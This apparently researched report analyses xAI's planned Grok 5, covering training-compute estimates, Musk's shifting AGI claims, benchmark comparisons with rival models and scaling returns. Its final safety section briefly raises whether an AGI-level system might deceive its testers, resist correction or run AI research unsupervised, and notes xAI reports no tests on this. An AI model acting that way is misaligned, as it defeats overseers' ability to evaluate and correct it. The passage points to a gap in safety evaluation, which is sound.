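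No formula determines how much reinforcement learning a model gets. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes OpenAI's choice partly to competitive pressure, because scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time. Musk is under similar pressure, but he has said that Grok 5 should beat Claude Opus 5.5, and that may require a long period of reinforcement learning. If xAI uses as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the totals in the worked example double.

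Adding SpaceX's engineering data would probably matter less. By the rule of thumb, another 5 trillion tokens would increase the computation for a 50-trillion-token run by a tenth.

These totals cover only the run that produces the finished model. They exclude experiments and failed runs, which can use more computation than that final run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. If xAI restarted the 6-trillion run or abandoned the 10-trillion one, the total computation for Grok 5 could be several times what the formula gives.

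### What holds across the range

Training Grok 5 will almost certainly take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act treats a model as a potential "systemic risk". Even the lowest case in the table is six times that level. Grok 5 is also likely to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, though that would no longer be unusual. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027.

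A shortage of computing power is also unlikely to explain most of the delay. If Grok 5 has 1 trillion active parameters, trains on 100 trillion tokens and gets only a quarter of the April cluster, pre-training would take 144 days. An equal amount of reinforcement learning at the same speed would bring the total to nine and a half months, still less than the nearly thirteen months between Musk's talk in November 2025 and December 7, 2026. These assumptions are fairly pessimistic. A quarter of the April cluster is about 139,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI had around 1.1 million available in mid-2026, including Google's 280,000 and whatever Anthropic used at Colossus 2.

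Even the original hardware seems to have had enough computing power to meet Musk's early deadline of the first quarter of 2026. Colossus 2 had about 278,000 H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2025, enough to pre-train the model with 600 billion active parameters in 22 days or the one with 1 trillion in 36. A shortage of computing power could explain the whole delay if Grok 5 uses most of its parameters for every token, or if xAI gave it a very small share of the cluster. Repeated training runs and problems with the new software seem more likely causes.

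## What has been claimed about Grok 5 and AGI, and what supports it?

Musk once gave Grok 5 about a 10% chance of being artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches humans across most mental work. He now says it will be the model that reaches AGI. The test results of xAI's released models do little to support that prediction. They better support a smaller claim, that Grok 5 will beat Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

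### The claims in order

| Date | Musk's claim about Grok 5 |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | It has a "non-trivial" chance of being AGI |
| November 2025 | The chance is about 10%, and it will be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin, on every metric |
| April 2026 | Asked which model would be AGI, he answers "Grok 5" |
| September 14, 2026 | Asked how close Grok 4.8 is to AGI, he replies that it will be Grok 5, which may also surpass everything then available |
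| November 10, 2026 | It should beat Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months |

Musk's September reply is hard to interpret. IT之家 reported it without a definition of AGI from Musk or the user who asked. The user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, so Musk could have meant that Grok 5 would be AGI or only that it would come close. Without a definition, it's also unclear what result would prove him wrong. People use "AGI" both for a model that does most office work as well as an average employee and for one that does any expert's job, which are very different achievements.

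His claims about rivals have become more modest over the same period. In November 2025 he said Grok 5 would lead on everything. A year later he compared it with a single competitor's model and said it "should" win. That caution fits badly with the claim about AGI, because someone who expected AGI within a few months would have little reason to hedge about beating a model already on sale.

### The case for a large jump

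Musk's supporters can point to several advantages: a much larger base model, one of the world's largest clusters, posts from X, SpaceX's engineering data and the rewritten training software. SpaceX also argues that the quality of intelligence rises with the amount of computation behind it.

The best evidence for this case is how well xAI has done with smaller models. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. That put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. Grok 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Grok 4.5, released little more than a month earlier, and 23 points higher than Grok 4.3.

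If Musk's April estimate of Claude Opus's size was right, and Opus 5 was about the same size, xAI came within two points of the leader with 40% of the parameters. It would then be reasonable to expect the same methods to produce a leading model at 6 trillion parameters.

Some early evidence also suggests that engineering data helps. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists "high-quality engineering data" among the additions to that model's training. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the next model scored 64% on EEBench, an electrical engineering benchmark, against 56.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. SpaceX's archive could extend that lead. It would probably help much less in medicine, where Grok 4.7 scored 56.7% on a test of clinical reasoning, against 62.1% for Fable 5.1.

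The benefits of the rewritten software are harder to see so far. Grok 4.8, which xAI trained with it, had not impressed Musk by November. But according to EconoTimes, he also called it a major departure from Grok 4.7 and said its evaluation scores were still rising during reinforcement learning, so he was judging an unfinished model.

### How Musk's ratings have held up

| Model | Musk's rating | Test results |
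|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | June 28: "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus" | 56 on the August index, against 63 for Opus 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 20: shared a post about its tie with Opus 5 for first place on an index of agentic work | 61 on the general index, against 63 for Opus 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 14: roughly level with Opus 5.0, but not 5.1 | Better than Grok 4.6 on all seven benchmarks in xAI's main table |
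| Grok 4.8 | November 10: does not match Opus 5.5 | Still in beta on December 7 |

Musk's ratings of models that xAI had nearly finished were mostly fair. The Grok 4.5 claim looks generous next to Opus 5, but the post quoted by IANS doesn't specify a version of Opus, and he may have meant an older one. The tie for Grok 4.6 was real but selective. The Agentic Index covers tool use and tasks with many steps, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). Opus 5 still led Artificial Analysis' general index. The rating of Grok 4.7 is plausible, since Grok 4.6 was only two points behind Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 improved on it.

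xAI's own comparisons leave out some of the competition. Its results table for Grok 4.6 includes Fable 5 but not Opus 5, the model at the top of the index. The table for Grok 4.7 again has no Opus model. It shows Grok 4.7 beating Fable 5.1 on three of seven benchmarks, covering software, electrical engineering and law, and losing on the other four.

The August index also made Grok 4.6 look somewhat better than it was, because parts of the index had become too easy to separate the best models. One example is Terminal-Bench, which tests software tasks carried out through a command line. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1, in line with the leaders. On the harder version 3.0, it scored 26% by xAI's figures, against 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 20.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%. Grok 4.7 then caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring 38%, but Fable 5.1 was already at 57.9%.

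xAI announced Grok 4.7 on September 21. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the next day, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that it outperformed the company's previous flagship models at a lower price. So the comparison in xAI's announcement was out of date within about a day.

By late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to a new version of its index with harder and more private tests. Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. Any Grok model in the ranking was therefore at least eight points behind Opus 5.5.

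These scores can't be compared directly with the August ones because the tests changed. The change may have hurt Grok in particular, since the new version dropped GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work on which Grok 4.6 had come second. Still, Musk's own remark about Grok 4.8 is consistent with the general picture that xAI was close to the lead in August and had fallen behind by the autumn.

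### What Grok 5 would have to beat

Overtaking Opus 5.5 looks achievable for Grok 5. In September Musk said that Grok 4.9, the model planned before Grok 5, might match GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable. Astra was one point behind Opus 5.5 on the October index, so if Grok 4.9 matches Astra, Grok 5 would need only a small further improvement. However, Musk made this forecast two months before he conceded that Grok 4.8 was behind, and neither Grok 4.8 nor Grok 4.9 has had a full release.

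Beating Opus 5.5 may not put Grok 5 in first place. On Musk's latest schedule, Opus 5.5 would be three and a half to almost five months old when Grok 5 overtakes it. 新智元 reported in early December that test outputs from what might be an Opus 5.6 were already circulating, though nobody had officially confirmed what the model was.

The November 2025 claim that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI "without exception" is much harder to meet, because no model leads on every metric. On the October index, Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models led the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on long office assignments. Grok 5 would have to beat all six models on the benchmarks they lead.

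None of these benchmarks has a score that would count as AGI. Even the leading models still fail at much ordinary work, at least by the standard the tests set. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, grades a model's change on whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept it, and the leader, Opus 5.5, scored 46%. But a low score doesn't always mean a model is worse than people, because some of the tests are too hard for nearly everyone. The October index includes research-level physics problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of those.

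### Does a larger model still help enough?

The main technical objection is that returns to size fall as models grow. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the relationship in 2022 with a formula of this kind:

**Prediction error ≈ floor + A ÷ parameters^0.34 + B ÷ tokens^0.28**

A and B are constants, and the floor is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Going from Grok 4.8's 2.5 trillion parameters to 6 trillion would reduce the second term by about 26%. Another increase of the same proportion, to around 14 trillion, would remove 26% of what was left, or about 19% of the original amount. Each such step adds more parameters than the one before and reduces the term by less. The DeepMind researchers fitted the formula to dense models much smaller than these, so the percentages are only a rough guide for Grok 5.

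Other methods have also been producing large gains. 新智元 cites GLM-5.4, whose repeated layers reportedly let its 750 billion parameters perform like 2 to 3 trillion. xAI's Grok 4.7 is only about 5% larger than Grok 4.6 but scored nearly twice as high on Terminal-Bench 4.0. xAI credits a new base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, though part of the gain may come from xAI testing Grok 4.7 at a higher effort level.

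Effort, or how much a model works on a problem before it answers, makes a surprisingly large difference. In Artificial Analysis' October tests, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, with the same parameters. The highest setting cost ten times as much per task.

Musk's own estimates further weaken the argument from size, because they make Claude Sonnet a fifth the size of Opus. If the 5.5 versions differ by a similar ratio, the smaller Sonnet beat Opus on long office assignments and came within four points of it on FrontierCode.

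However, a small reduction in errors can matter a great deal in long tasks. If any mistake ruins a 200-step task, a model that gets 99% of the steps right will finish about 13% of the time, while one that gets 99.5% right will finish about 37% of the time. xAI could also combine a larger base model with the other methods, by applying the same reinforcement learning to 6 trillion parameters and letting the finished model work just as long on each problem.

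Size probably helps most with factual knowledge, which a model has to store in its parameters. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult exam questions, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. A 6-trillion-parameter Grok could plausibly take the lead on tests of factual knowledge. That would be an advance, but knowing more facts would not make it AGI.

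新智元 argues that a decisive lead for Grok 5 would encourage other laboratories to keep enlarging their base models, and that a disappointing result would push them towards better designs and data. It also warns that one model can't prove or disprove the general relationship between model size and capability. Grok 5 will differ from its predecessors in data and software as well as size, so outsiders will struggle to tell which of these caused any change in performance.

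### Safety commitments

xAI's recent safety claims concern the models it has already released. When it launched Grok 4.6, it described its widest-ever set of tests before release, along with outside testing, but the announcement gave no results from them.

The Grok 4.7 announcement was more specific. xAI said it had built an entirely new set of safeguards. On HackerBench, its own benchmark of risky and malicious computer security requests, the model let through 3.3% of risky prompts that could serve either attack or defense. It scored 62.4% on a biosafety benchmark from the company LatchBio, which xAI said was the best result. xAI has also given selected security partners access to the model's offensive skills for defense research.

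These tests measure whether people can misuse the model. A system that matched humans across most mental work would raise other questions, such as whether it would deceive its testers, resist correction or carry out AI research without supervision. Neither announcement gives results on these questions. xAI listed "augmenting AI research" among the legitimate uses that the Grok 4.6 safeguards should allow.

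xAI has had a general risk management framework since 2025, but neither announcement reports results against it. They also don't mention Grok 5, or any condition that xAI would have to meet before releasing a model it considered to be AGI.
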